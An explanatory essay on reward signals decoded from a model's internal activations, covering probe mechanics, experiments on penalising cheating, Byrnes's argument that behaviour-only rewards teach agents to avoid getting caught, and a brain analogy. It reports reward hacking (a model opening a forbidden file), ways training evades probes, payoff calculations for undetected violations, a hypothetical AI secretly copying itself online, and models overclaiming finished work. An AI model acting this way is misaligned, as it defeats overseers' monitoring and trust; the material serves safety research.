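# Reward signals that decode a model's internal concepts

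## How a decoder turns internal activations into reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and feedback. The system attempts a task, a rule called the reward function gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. In nearly all practical work, the reward function depends only on results that an outsider can see, such as the score in a game, the tests a program passes, or the rating a person gives to an answer. Newer methods also use a small classifier that estimates, from the numbers a neural network computes as it works, whether a concept such as "this claim is false" or "I am breaking a rule" is present. The reward function then includes this estimate.

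Researchers disagree about whether training on rewards decoded from a model's activations is necessary, merely useful, or a serious mistake. Several of their arguments depend on details such as which network supplies the activations and whether gradients pass through the classifier during training, so this section explains the mechanics first.

### From activations to a score

The policy is the model being trained. A language model policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training samples some answers, computes their rewards, and changes the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the answers with higher rewards more probable.

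The number puzzle Countdown shows how training can go wrong when the reward depends only on results. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to combine given numbers into a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. The target itself is in a separate file that the prompt forbids the model to open. A correct solution earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on how many attempts it took, and a failure earns 0. The model can earn full reward without cheating, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval. But opening the forbidden file doesn't lower the reward, and within ten updates the share of attempts that opened it rose from about 0.15 to 1.00. In this puzzle, a programmer could check a log of the files the model opened. In harder cases no such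 log exists, and the model's internal state may be the best evidence available.

That internal state consists of activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network computes for each token (a word or word fragment). Each list is often several thousand numbers long, and z denotes the list at one chosen layer. A language model's initial training text doesn't come with labels for true and false sentences, but whether a sentence is true affects what is likely to follow it, so tracking truth can help the network predict text. A quantity that a network represents without being explicitly trained to do so is called a latent variable. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models often track such variables even when they cannot state them accurately.

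A decoder is a classifier that estimates a latent variable from activations, and a probe is a small decoder, often a single linear layer. To build one for harmfulness, Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, took 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, ran them through a model and recorded the activations at one layer. Every token inherited the label of its whole answer. They then fitted a set of weights w and an offset b to separate the two groups. In its most common form a linear probe computes

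p = sigmoid(w·z + b), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The product w·z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid maps this sum to a value p between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, 2.2 gives 0.9, and −2.9 gives 0.05.

If a probe predicts a concept well, the activations carry information about that concept, but the model may not use it. Prasad and colleagues treat the probe's output as the model's degree of belief, and they consider this interpretation better supported when changing the relevant activations also changes the model's behavior.

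The decoder scores each token in an answer, but the reward is a single number, so the designer has to choose how to combine the scores. One option is to average them. Fel and colleagues took the maximum on Countdown, so a single suspicious token could set the score for the whole answer. The decoder can also be more complex than one linear layer. Libon and colleagues tried sixteen probes at once, any of which could flag a token.

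### Trained probes and differences of means

A simpler way to get a direction for w is to average the activations over examples that have the concept and subtract the average over examples that lack it. This difference of means requires no fitting, and it has a slightly different meaning from the direction a trained probe finds, which Fel and colleagues explain with a distinction from neuroimaging. The difference of means is a "pattern", which shows how the activations move when the concept changes, while the trained probe is a "filter", which shows the combination of activations from which the concept is easiest to detect.

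The difference of means and a probe fitted by least squares can point in quite different directions. In an invented network with only two activations, cheating raises the first by 2 on average and the second by 1. The activations also vary independently for unrelated reasons, with variance 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The difference of means is (2, 1), so it weights the first activation twice as heavily as the second. The least-squares probe in effect divides each difference by the variance of the noise, which gives weights in the proportion 0.5 to 4. It weights the second activation eight times as heavily as the first because the second is less noisy.

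The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative examples above positive ones. In the two-activation example, with bell-shaped noise, the difference of means reaches about 0.81 and the trained probe about 0.94. Fel and colleagues report that the AUROC of a probe for harmful answers fell from 0.87 to 0.30 after 400 updates in which training passed through the probe itself.

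A probe can have a perfect AUROC while giving every example nearly the same score, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A reward also depends on their size, so Prasad and colleagues checked calibration as well. If a probe is calibrated, about 70 per cent of the cases it scores at 0.7 should be real positives.

The difference of means can still be a source of reward despite its worse detection, and Fel and colleagues used it for some of their main results. But it requires labels that fall into two classes. *Value Probes* (2026), on automated searches for conversations that make a model misbehave, started with differences of means but switched to trained linear probes because its labels were graded scores from a judge, which a trained probe can fit without splitting them into two classes.

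### From a score to a reward

The simplest way to use the probe is to subtract its output from the task reward:

r′ = r − λp

Here r is the ordinary reward, r′ is the shaped reward that training increases, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, λ = 0.5 and a model produces three solutions to the same problem, all of which pass the tests.

| Solution | r | p | r′ | r′ minus the average |
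|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, high probe score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.275 |
| Honest | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | +0.125 |
| Cheating, low probe score | 1 | 0.05 | 0.975 | +0.150 |

Without the penalty, all three solutions get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. With it, the honest solution gets a much higher reward than the obvious cheat, but the cheat that the probe scores at 0.05 gets the highest. The last column matters because many current training methods compare each answer with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt. Such a method would make the obvious cheat less likely and the other two solutions more likely, with the strongest push towards the undetected cheat.

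The example favors honesty by assuming that the honest attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that honest attempts pass the tests only half the time and earn 0 otherwise. Their average shaped reward is then 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.55 earned by even the cheat with the high probe score. Honest attempts earn more than that cheat only if λ exceeds 0.625. But raising λ too far can also cause problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that when the penalty is frequent or heavy enough to dominate the reward, the model mainly learns how to avoid the penalty.

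Working systems use variants of this formula. Wong and colleagues turned the probe's output into a yes or no, with the threshold set so that about 5 per cent of innocent examples would trigger it. On Countdown, Fel and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each attempt's score was above or below the average for the 32 attempts at the same puzzle, so an attempt with a below-average score got a bonus. They also shrank the penalty when the task rewards within the group were close together. A group that consisted only of the three solutions in the table would therefore receive no penalty, since all three earned 1. With this method, attempts on Countdown that opened the forbidden file nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and the share of honest solutions ended at 0.96 to 0.98.

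A probe can be used in training as a penalty on the reward. Libon and colleagues list two other ways to use one: adding its score directly to the loss, which training minimises, and using it to label which of two answers a model should prefer.

### Whose activations

So far "the activations" has been ambiguous. The network whose activations the decoder sees is the reader model, and designers have three choices.

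The model whose activations the probe reads can be the current policy. Training then changes those activations, so the probe may score the same answer differently from one week to the next.

The probe can read activations from a frozen copy of the policy, saved before training began. The policy writes an answer, the copy processes the finished text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues computed their rewards this way. Because the copy's weights never change, the same text in the same context always gets the same score.

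The activations can also come from a model other than the policy. In one version of the Countdown experiment, the 9-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions and a frozen 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-35B, processed them. Fel and colleagues had to estimate a new concept direction for the larger model, because a direction in one network's activations has no meaning in another's.

Reading activations from a frozen copy or a separate model requires keeping a second network in memory and running a second pass over every answer. If the probe reads the current policy's activations instead, it can in principle run while the model generates the answer, though few training systems have this built in.

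### Two routes into the weights

In the earlier example, the probe's output for a cheat was 0.05. A policy whose cheats used to score 0.9 could reach that output in two ways. It could write a different cheating solution that the probe wrongly scores low, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Or it could write the same solution, word for word, while its internal activations change so that the probe no longer responds, which they call representation evasion. Whether training encourages the first or the second depends on how the probe's score enters the update.

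A little calculus makes this exact. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and p(y) the probe's output for that answer. The expected penalty is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y) times p(y). Training changes the policy's weights, and if the policy is also the reader, both factors depend on those weights. The product rule then gives two terms:

∇E[p] = E[ p(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇p(y) ]

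The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E stands for the average over sampled answers. Fel and colleagues' framework, Mechanistic Shaping, uses a version with the same structure that adds up the penalty over the steps of an answer and can discount later steps.

In the first term, the probe's score multiplies ∇log π(y), the change in weights that makes answer y more likely. Because the score is a penalty, training moves the weights the opposite way, and high-scoring answers become rarer relative to low-scoring ones. The update uses only the score's value, so the same number typed in by hand would have the same effect. This term changes which answers the policy samples, but it does not favour producing the same answer with different activations.

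The second term, the direct gradient, measures how the score of a fixed answer would change if the weights changed. For a linear probe, it is computed by backpropagating from p through w to the activations, then through all the earlier layers to the weights that produced them. In the invented example, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.05 means lowering w·z + b from about 2.2 to about −2.9. Any shift in the activations that lowers w·z by about 5.1 is enough, and the shortest such shift is directly opposite w. The wording of the answer does not have to change. Neel Nanda (2026) writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that differentiating through a probe's score gives the model "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

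The programmer can remove the second term by "detaching" the score, which means treating it as a constant when computing the update, or keep the term by leaving the score attached. The reinforcement learning methods commonly used for language models detach it automatically because they never differentiate through the reward function. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this literature, emphasizes this point and credits the proof to Taufeeque and colleagues in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Libon and colleagues left the score attached. They had no task reward and trained the model to bring the probe's raw score below −1 for every token, with another loss term to keep the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model removes the second term even without detaching, because once the text is fixed, the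 policy's weights cannot affect the frozen copy's activations.

Training on a detached score can still change the activations that the probe reads. If the current policy is the reader, every update that changes what the model writes also changes the weights that compute its activations, and those activations can drift away from what the probe learned to recognise. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, and Wong and colleagues observed it. In all their runs with an ordinary probe penalty and no gradient through the probe, the model first found cheating solutions that the probe misjudged, and later its activations shifted as well. Detaching the score is still useful because it removes the most direct way for training to make the probe useless, but training can still do so indirectly.

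### How an ordinary reward model differs

Language models already learn from rewards that another neural network computes. An ordinary reward model is usually a language model itself, trained on examples of good and bad answers or on people's choices between pairs of answers. It takes the text of an answer and returns a number. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) uses such reward models as a standard example of what he calls a "behaviorist" reward, one that depends only on visible actions and the state of the world.

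Reward models and probes do differ, but the difference is easy to overstate. A reward model also has activations, and a commenter on Nanda's essay observes that one with a linear output layer is basically a probe on its own final layer. One difference is that training a reward model usually adjusts the whole network. Prasad and colleagues argue that a model this flexible can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new answers. A probe leaves the network unchanged and fits only a few thousand weights on top, so it has to rely on concepts the network already represents.

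The other difference is which network's activations are used. A reward model processes the policy's text from outside, and mechanically, so does a probe on a frozen copy. Only a probe on the current policy measures the activations of the network that generates the text.

### Three positions

Byrnes argues that a reward based only on visible behaviour will eventually teach a capable AI to avoid getting caught, so only rewards that also depend on the agent's thoughts could be safe. Prasad and colleagues, who propose reinforcement learning from feature rewards, make the more practical claim that concepts already present in a model are an efficient and useful source of supervision for qualities, such as factual accuracy, that take substantial resources to check from outside. Both positions conflict with a rule from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden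 technique*, that developers should train only on the final output and never on a technique for inspecting how the model produced it. He argues that such training teaches the model to defeat the technique, so people lose sight of misbehaviour where they most need to see it.

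## The case that reward must depend on what an agent is thinking

A developer who wants an honest AI might give it negative reward for lying. But the reward function can respond only to lies that a person or a program detects, so in practice the AI gets negative reward for getting caught lying. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes remarks that negative reward for lying sounds like a good idea and negative reward for getting caught lying sounds like a bad one, although they are the same reward function. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025, revised 2026), he argues that a sufficiently capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught, so he wants the reward to depend on the agent's thoughts as well.

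### Two kinds of reward

Byrnes calls behaviour-based rewards "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that, in what he admits is a caricature, refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. A thought-based reward also depends on the learner's internal states.

Almost all existing rewards are behaviour-based, and Byrnes finds two traditions among them. The older one comes from game-playing agents and rewards an outcome, such as a high score in an Atari game. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he criticises a recent proposal of this type by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect agents to find plenty of reward signals in the world. The other tradition comes from language models and uses reward models, which look safer because their training examples can cover honesty as well as success. They still score only the text, so two identical answers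 get the same reward even if the policy wrote one sincerely and the other to please the grader.

A probe on the current policy's activations gives a reward that depends on what the policy is thinking. If the probe is instead applied to a frozen copy that processes only the finished text, then strictly speaking the reward depends only on that text. If Byrnes is right, his argument also applies to the frozen-copy method.

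### How an agent learns not to get caught

Byrnes mostly writes about what he calls brain-like AGI, a future AI that could invent technologies and run long projects using algorithms similar to the brain's. He expects such a system to have a world model, which predicts what a plan would lead to, and a value function, which estimates how much reward the plan would bring. The agent chooses plans that its value function scores highly. When it receives an actual reward, learning moves the value function's estimates closer to that reward. The agent "wants" something if its value function gives high scores to plans that include it.

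The agent can learn a rule from punishment only by sometimes breaking it, and every overseer misses some violations, especially borderline ones. So during training, some violations bring punishment and others bring reward. "Follow the rules" predicts these results fairly well, but "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" predicts them better, so the value function moves towards the second as it becomes more accurate.

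A good motive doesn't protect the agent from this, as Byrnes argues in *Self-dialogue* (2025), an earlier and much longer version of the argument written as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. Suppose an agent gets reward for stating things it believes. Sooner or later it will state something it is only 95 per cent sure of and get the same reward, and later something it is 90 per cent sure of. The reward shapes what the agent states but not its reasons, which can drift. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly describes reinforcement learning as strengthening patterns of thought according to the behaviour they cause. Two patterns that cause the same behaviour would therefore be strengthened equally.

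All of this can happen without the agent thinking about getting caught. Byrnes started with a strong intuition otherwise, but gives it up by the end of *Self-dialogue*. The agent might simply dislike the kind of cheating that leaves visible traces, just as someone can enjoy twenty dishes before noticing that they all contain cashews. Byrnes considers this the best case, but still very bad, because the agent has nothing against cheating that leaves no trace.

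A small invented example shows what the argument requires. A violation pays 1 if nobody notices and −10 if someone does, and following the rule pays 0. If q is the chance of getting caught, the average payoff of a violation is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 = 1 − 11q,

which is positive when q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An overseer who catches 20 per cent of violations seems safe, since the average violation then pays −1.2. But suppose that half the violations are clumsy, with a 38 per cent chance of getting caught, and half are careful, with a 2 per cent chance. The clumsy ones pay −3.18 on average and the careful ones pay 0.78. An agent that can tell them apart does best by committing only the careful ones. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold to 1/101, which would deter even the careful violations here, but an agent that found a still safer kind would be back in profit.

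Byrnes expects the lesson to apply far beyond petty cheating. His standard example is an AI in a lab that wants to secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. The copy would help with almost any goal that training might have produced. It could buy computing power for an AI that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great paper. Byrnes calls an AI with such wishes a schemer if it pretends to cooperate while looking for an opportunity, even if none ever comes. He doesn't consider this part of the argument conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy.

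### What a decoder would have to achieve

If a decoder catches the violations, its hit rate h (the share of violations it flags) replaces q, and the threshold stays the same. Violations have a lower expected reward than honesty once h exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. False alarms raise this threshold. If the decoder also flags 5 per cent of honest actions, and each flag subtracts 10 from the reward, honest actions average −0.5 and h has to exceed 1.5/11, or about 14 per cent. Many probes have far higher hit rates on the examples that researchers use to test them.

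The hit rate has to stay above the threshold for every kind of violation the agent can learn to distinguish, which is difficult. In the table, people and the decoder catch violations independently, and false alarms are left out.

| Kind of violation | People catch | Decoder catches | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 38% | no decoder | −3.18 |
| Careful | 2% | no decoder | 0.78 |
| Careful, of a kind the decoder reads well | 2% | 60% | −5.69 |
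| Careful, of a kind the decoder mostly misses | 2% | 3% | 0.46 |

With the decoder in place, most careful violations have a much lower expected reward than complying. The kind the decoder misses still earns more, and training will reinforce it if the agent ever finds it. A decoder's worst accuracy on anything the policy can find therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

### Omega and the aliens

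Byrnes uses himself as an example to show that reward can discourage harm that nobody will ever discover. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being who hates aliens, offers him a button. Pressing it would put a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of one intelligent alien and prevent 100,000 people from ever contracting HIV. The alien lives so far away that no signal can pass between it and Earth, and nobody will ever know what Byrnes did. He would press the button, but Omega returns every day with a worse bargain. By day ten, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse, and he would refuse to press it.

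An AI trained on behaviour-based reward gets a similar series of offers. It first breaks a rule in a small, deniable way, nobody notices, and it gets rewarded. Bigger opportunities follow, and each success makes the next violation more attractive. Byrnes says his own case differs because he feels bad as soon as he thinks about the aliens suffering. He takes this feeling to be negative reward from his brain, as real as the pain of stubbing a toe. The AI gets negative reward only if somebody catches it.

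In the invented example's terms, Omega has set q to zero. An agent with a behaviour-based reward then gets the full benefit of every press. A compassionate agent also receives a penalty that grows with the harm it believes it is causing, so Byrnes would accept the speck of dust but refuse to destroy the planet. The penalty applies even when nobody is watching, because it depends on the agent's own belief about the harm. This also creates a loophole, since a person who manages not to think about the aliens avoids most of the penalty.

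Commenters on the essay doubted that people are as decent as the Omega story suggests. One guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent would keep pressing, and argued that most people behave well because they need other people and because the police usually catch those who don't. Another pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even while watching slaves suffer, and that concern for distant strangers owes a lot to culture and deliberate reasoning. Byrnes largely agreed with the first commenter, and replied that he uses human kindness only to prove that such a reward is possible. He told the second that indifference needs no special explanation, but that compassion is puzzling for anyone who thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner. This defence is reasonable, but it means the story shows only that some learners can care about harm nobody sees. The story gives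 little evidence about how reliably they care, and none about whether engineers could reproduce this in a machine.

Byrnes thinks that one kind of thought-based reward, a drive for curiosity, makes alignment harder. Some game-playing agents get a "curiosity" reward for reaching situations that their own model of the world predicts badly, which helped them explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This reward is thought-based because it depends on the agent's internal predictions. Byrnes therefore sees dependence on thoughts as necessary but far from sufficient, and it matters a great deal which thoughts the reward depends on.

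### Trying to catch more violations

Several objections amount to proposals for raising q. For example, developers could set honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and punish an AI that takes them. Byrnes replies with the example of a prisoner who was harshly punished each of the few times he tried to escape. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take everyone to a country that won't send them back. Anyone would expect him to leave, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him want to escape any less. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns to choose scones more carefully but still likes good ones. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check on an AI's behaviour, but he doesn't expect them to give it good motives.

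The prison analogy assumes part of what it is meant to prove. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas an AI gets many of its desires from training, and early punishment might prevent a desire to escape from forming at all. *Self-dialogue* gives a better reply. Even if weak AIs can't distinguish honeypots from real chances to escape, developers would also have to catch flattery, slanted descriptions and every other small way to win approval dishonestly. Rewarding any they missed would still teach the AI that it can benefit from undetected violations.

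Byrnes is also skeptical of collecting more labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. An AI that can fool a human observer can fool a classifier trained on that observer's labels, and classifiers also give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs. *Self-dialogue* describes an AI that enjoys videos of happy people because they happen to trigger its reward. While editing its own videos, it notices that certain odd textures make them even more enjoyable, so it uses more of those textures, exploiting a flaw in the classifier without having planned to.

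Developers could penalise unfamiliar situations, but Byrnes objects that this would also stop the AI from having new ideas. One commenter proposed a more flexible version, in which the reward function estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from its estimate of the reward. The AI would have a reason to investigate a promising idea cautiously before acting on it, because evidence would shrink the deduction. This would answer Byrnes's objection if the uncertainty estimate were reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is hard to guarantee for a trained classifier.

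The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that the reward function should get smarter alongside the agent, perhaps with the help of AI assistants. Byrnes objected that the assistants wouldn't be perfect and might scheme too. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments to *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is still a high bar. He accused Byrnes of assuming that the hostile AI had perfect abilities while the helpful ones were full of flaws. To address the risk of scheming assistants, Shah suggested starting with a human who isn't scheming and using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next.

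Byrnes accepted part of this and rewrote the passage. He also played down his earlier claim that small faults grade into large ones, as flattery does into manipulation and then mind control. He now grants that good assistants might keep an AI from sliding very far, but maintains that it would still want to break rules whenever it could do so safely. He compares it to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then says he wants to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child from going, but preventing the desire would require keeping him off every hill and tree.

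Shah is right that overseers don't have to be perfect to deter violations. In the invented example, an overseer who catches 10 per cent of every kind of violation makes all of them unprofitable. Byrnes is right only if the agent can pick out some kind of violation that overseers catch much less often. That seems likely for a very capable agent with human overseers, but it is an open question when the overseers are nearly as capable as the agent.

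### Reasons the agent might learn honesty anyway

Byrnes disagrees with optimists who hope that training will favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than the same rule with an exception. He argues that reinforcement learning handles exceptions well. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. A preference for simple rules might decide which rule the agent learns if there were no evidence either way, but the agent has seen undetected violations bring reward. He also doubts that the honest rule is simpler. Both "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" require a model of what the other person believes, and he expects the agent to learn the second one first, since people show their annoyance when they catch someone.

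Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose have argued that a secret plan would waste parts of the network that could be doing useful work, so training would remove it. *Self-dialogue* answers that language models keep facts they almost never use, such as the name of a street in a small Minnesota town. The optimist in the dialogue objects that an obscure fact sits unused, while a schemer would have to keep working out that it should behave well for now. Byrnes finally replies that it wouldn't have to, because training could produce a network that acts normally by habit and changes course only when it notices a safe opportunity.

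Shah raised a different doubt. Rewards respond to what an agent did within a limited period, which is short at present, so training should encourage schemes only if they earn reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people plan well beyond anything they have experienced; his ten-year-old son, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because the most valuable work requires long memory. A method called MONA deliberately keeps the period short by rewarding each step according to an overseer's judgement of it, without waiting for later results. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make an AI too weak to be useful, but that objection does not apply to a developer willing to accept a weaker system.

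### Present language models

Developers have trained language models on human feedback for years, and those models don't seem to be plotting to seize power. In *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes agrees that today's models generally seem nice, and he finds it implausible that their niceness is a front. He thinks this is because most of their ability comes from pretraining, in which they learn to predict human text, so they largely imitate what people write. Training on human feedback then adjusts them only slightly, and when it goes wrong, the result tends to be harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over.

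He therefore limits the argument to systems whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. A flawed reward makes a weak learner behave in silly ways, but a strong learner can exploit the flaw with intelligent plans that nobody foresaw. He didn't think the argument applied to language models when he wrote the essay, and he left open whether it would apply to later ones. But he is more worried about reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, such as those for programming tasks, and expects it to weaken the good habits that models pick up from human text.

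Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives this worry some support. It describes models that oversell their work, stop early and claim to have finished, and cheat on very difficult tasks without admitting it. These problems are most common where a program can't easily check the result, as the getting-caught argument predicts. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also from Redwood Research, finds that the misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles what a desire to perform well in training and evaluations would produce. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that this trend might continue because reasoning about how to get reward can become dominant as training covers more varied tasks, even if it starts out rare.

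None of this is scheming in Byrnes's sense. He dismissed the lies of OpenAI's model o3 as irrelevant because they were obvious, and developers know how to train away obvious faults. That is consistent with his theory but makes it hard to test, because visible cheating doesn't count as the failure he predicts and successful scheming would be hard to detect. The most useful evidence would come from models that behave differently when they have good reason to believe that nobody can check.

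### From a failed reward to a better one

Even if Byrnes is right that behaviour-based reward fails, it doesn't follow that thought-based reward succeeds. He says in his conclusion that the essay's main unsatisfying aspect is that he hasn't explained why it would.

One commenter asked whether the argument applies equally to any imperfect thought-based reward. With a decoder in the reward, the rule that best predicts reward becomes "don't lie unless neither people nor the decoder will notice", and the agent could learn to fake the internal signature of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and said the argument certainly applies to some thought-based rewards, such as curiosity. His reply about labelled examples raises a problem for him here too, because a decoder also learns from labelled examples. If reinforcement learning finds text that fools a reward model, it may also find activations that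 fool a probe.

Another commenter's example shows how an intelligent agent might do this on purpose. A man's quickest route to work runs through a passage that smells terrible. His dislike of the smell gives him no reason to object to wearing a mask, so he buys one. The commenter was describing any preference that works only as an immediate reaction, and a penalty on certain thoughts could easily produce one. An agent that finds the thought "I am deceiving someone" unpleasant could stop deceiving people, or it could arrange to deceive them without having the thought.

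To choose violations that people will miss, an agent has to represent in its network which violations those are. This gives a decoder an advantage over an outside observer, because it may have more to read as the agent gets more careful, even though there is less to see from outside. Getting decoded would then differ from getting caught, but only if the decoder reads the representation the agent actually uses and training doesn't move that representation out of the decoder's reach.

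One commenter proposed studying these conditions in toy environments by penalising activations that initially correlate with misbehaviour and recording which rewards lead to misbehaviour quickly, slowly or never. Byrnes's evidence that some thought-based reward can work comes from the human brain. He suspects it works there partly because the brain's learned detector for other people updates only when someone is physically present, so people don't unlearn compassion for those who are absent.

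## How a learned decoder could feed reward in the brain

If people feel bad when they think of a friend in pain, some part of the brain must detect that thought and turn it into negative reward. It is hard to see how evolution could have built this detector, because genes have to specify it before the person has learned what a friend is. Byrnes proposes an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint based on his 2024 essay. His mechanism resembles a probe whose output feeds into the reward.

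### Concepts without labels

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts with random connections and learns throughout life. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and estimates how well they will go. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of circuits that genes specify in detail. It triggers innate reactions, such as a racing heart, and computes reward, which is negative for pain, for example, and positive for eating when hungry.

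The brain's learning subsystem represents everything a person learns about the world as unlabelled patterns of activity. No gene can wire "the spider neurons" to a fear circuit, because which neurons represent spiders depends on the person's experience. Social reactions are even harder to explain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. For this to hurt, a pattern that combines grammar, politics and his knowledge of Rita must somehow reach an innate circuit that represents none of these things. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols inside a system become connected to what they stand for.

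Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't help much, because a learning algorithm needs a signal indicating when it is right, and some circuit has to compute that signal. Byrnes admits that one could instead reject his premise that people learn their concepts from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists think that genes build some concepts in directly. He replies in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that connecting a concept to sights, sounds and situations is most of the work, and that people have to learn those connections anyway.

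### A predictor that gets its labels from reflexes

The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. When something skitters across the floor, a circuit in the brainstem responds to the pattern of movement and triggers a jump in arousal. The circuit mistakenly responds to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it can miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. But genes can build it without any learned concept of a spider, and its response can serve as a label.

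Byrnes thinks that small groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, use these labels to learn which thoughts go with which reactions. He calls such a group a short-term predictor, or a thought assessor. Its inputs are the current patterns of activity in the learning subsystem. Its output is an estimate of how strong one particular innate reaction will be a fraction of a second later. The reaction that then occurs is the label. In the simplest version, each connection changes by

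η × (reaction − prediction) × input,

where η is the learning rate. If the reaction is stronger than the prediction, the connections from the active inputs get stronger. After a few spiders, the predictor responds to the learned concept of a spider, although nothing in its design refers to spiders. Byrnes expects the brain to have many such predictors, for reactions such as goosebumps, crying and the release of stress hormones. Another predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, which makes it the brain's value function.

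The steering subsystem can use the prediction in two ways. When innate circuits have direct evidence, they set the reaction, and any difference between that reaction and the prediction trains the predictor. When they have no such evidence, the predictor's output triggers the predicted reaction. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". It lets an animal start making digestive enzymes before food arrives, and it can make a person's heart race when somebody mentions a spider.

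Deferring to the predictor also preserves what it has learned. If it predicts a reaction of 0.5 and the steering subsystem produces 0.5, the error is zero and no connection changes. As long as the person's thoughts stay the same, the predictor will keep making the same prediction until an innate circuit overrides it.

### Why the fear of an unseen spider lasts

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) compares seeing a spider with having good reason to believe one is nearby. Both situations are dangerous. Genes can build a detector for a visible spider, but there is no direct way to detect that a person has just heard about one. The two situations are linked only because they activate overlapping concepts.

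An ordinary reinforcement learner could also use this overlap, but the effect wouldn't last. Suppose a visible spider brings a reward of −1 and hearing about a spider brings no reward. The learner estimates reward by adding up three weights: a if it is thinking about a spider, b if it can see one, and c if somebody has mentioned one. All three start at zero. After many visible spiders, a and b are both −0.5, which correctly total −1. The first time somebody mentions a spider, the estimate is a + c = −0.5, so the learner is uneasy. But no negative reward follows, and with more experience of both situations the weights settle at a = −1/3, b = −2/3 and c = +1/3. The estimate is still −1 for a visible spider, but 0 for one that somebody mentions. Such a learner could also make itself feel better after seeing a spider by closing its eyes.

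A predictor placed before the reward learns from visible spiders in the same way, so it predicts a full reaction to a visible spider and a reaction of 0.5 to a mentioned one. The steering subsystem defers to this prediction and produces a real reaction at half strength, which brings a real reward of −0.5. The learner's negative estimate is now accurate, so further experience confirms it.

| | Reward for hearing of a spider | Learner's estimate at first | Learner's estimate later |
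|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor before the reward | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Predictor before the reward | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Byrnes calls this generalisation "upstream" of the reward signal. It changes the reward itself, so the learner has nothing to correct. Generalisation "downstream" of the signal is a guess about reward, and learning removes the guess if it is wrong.

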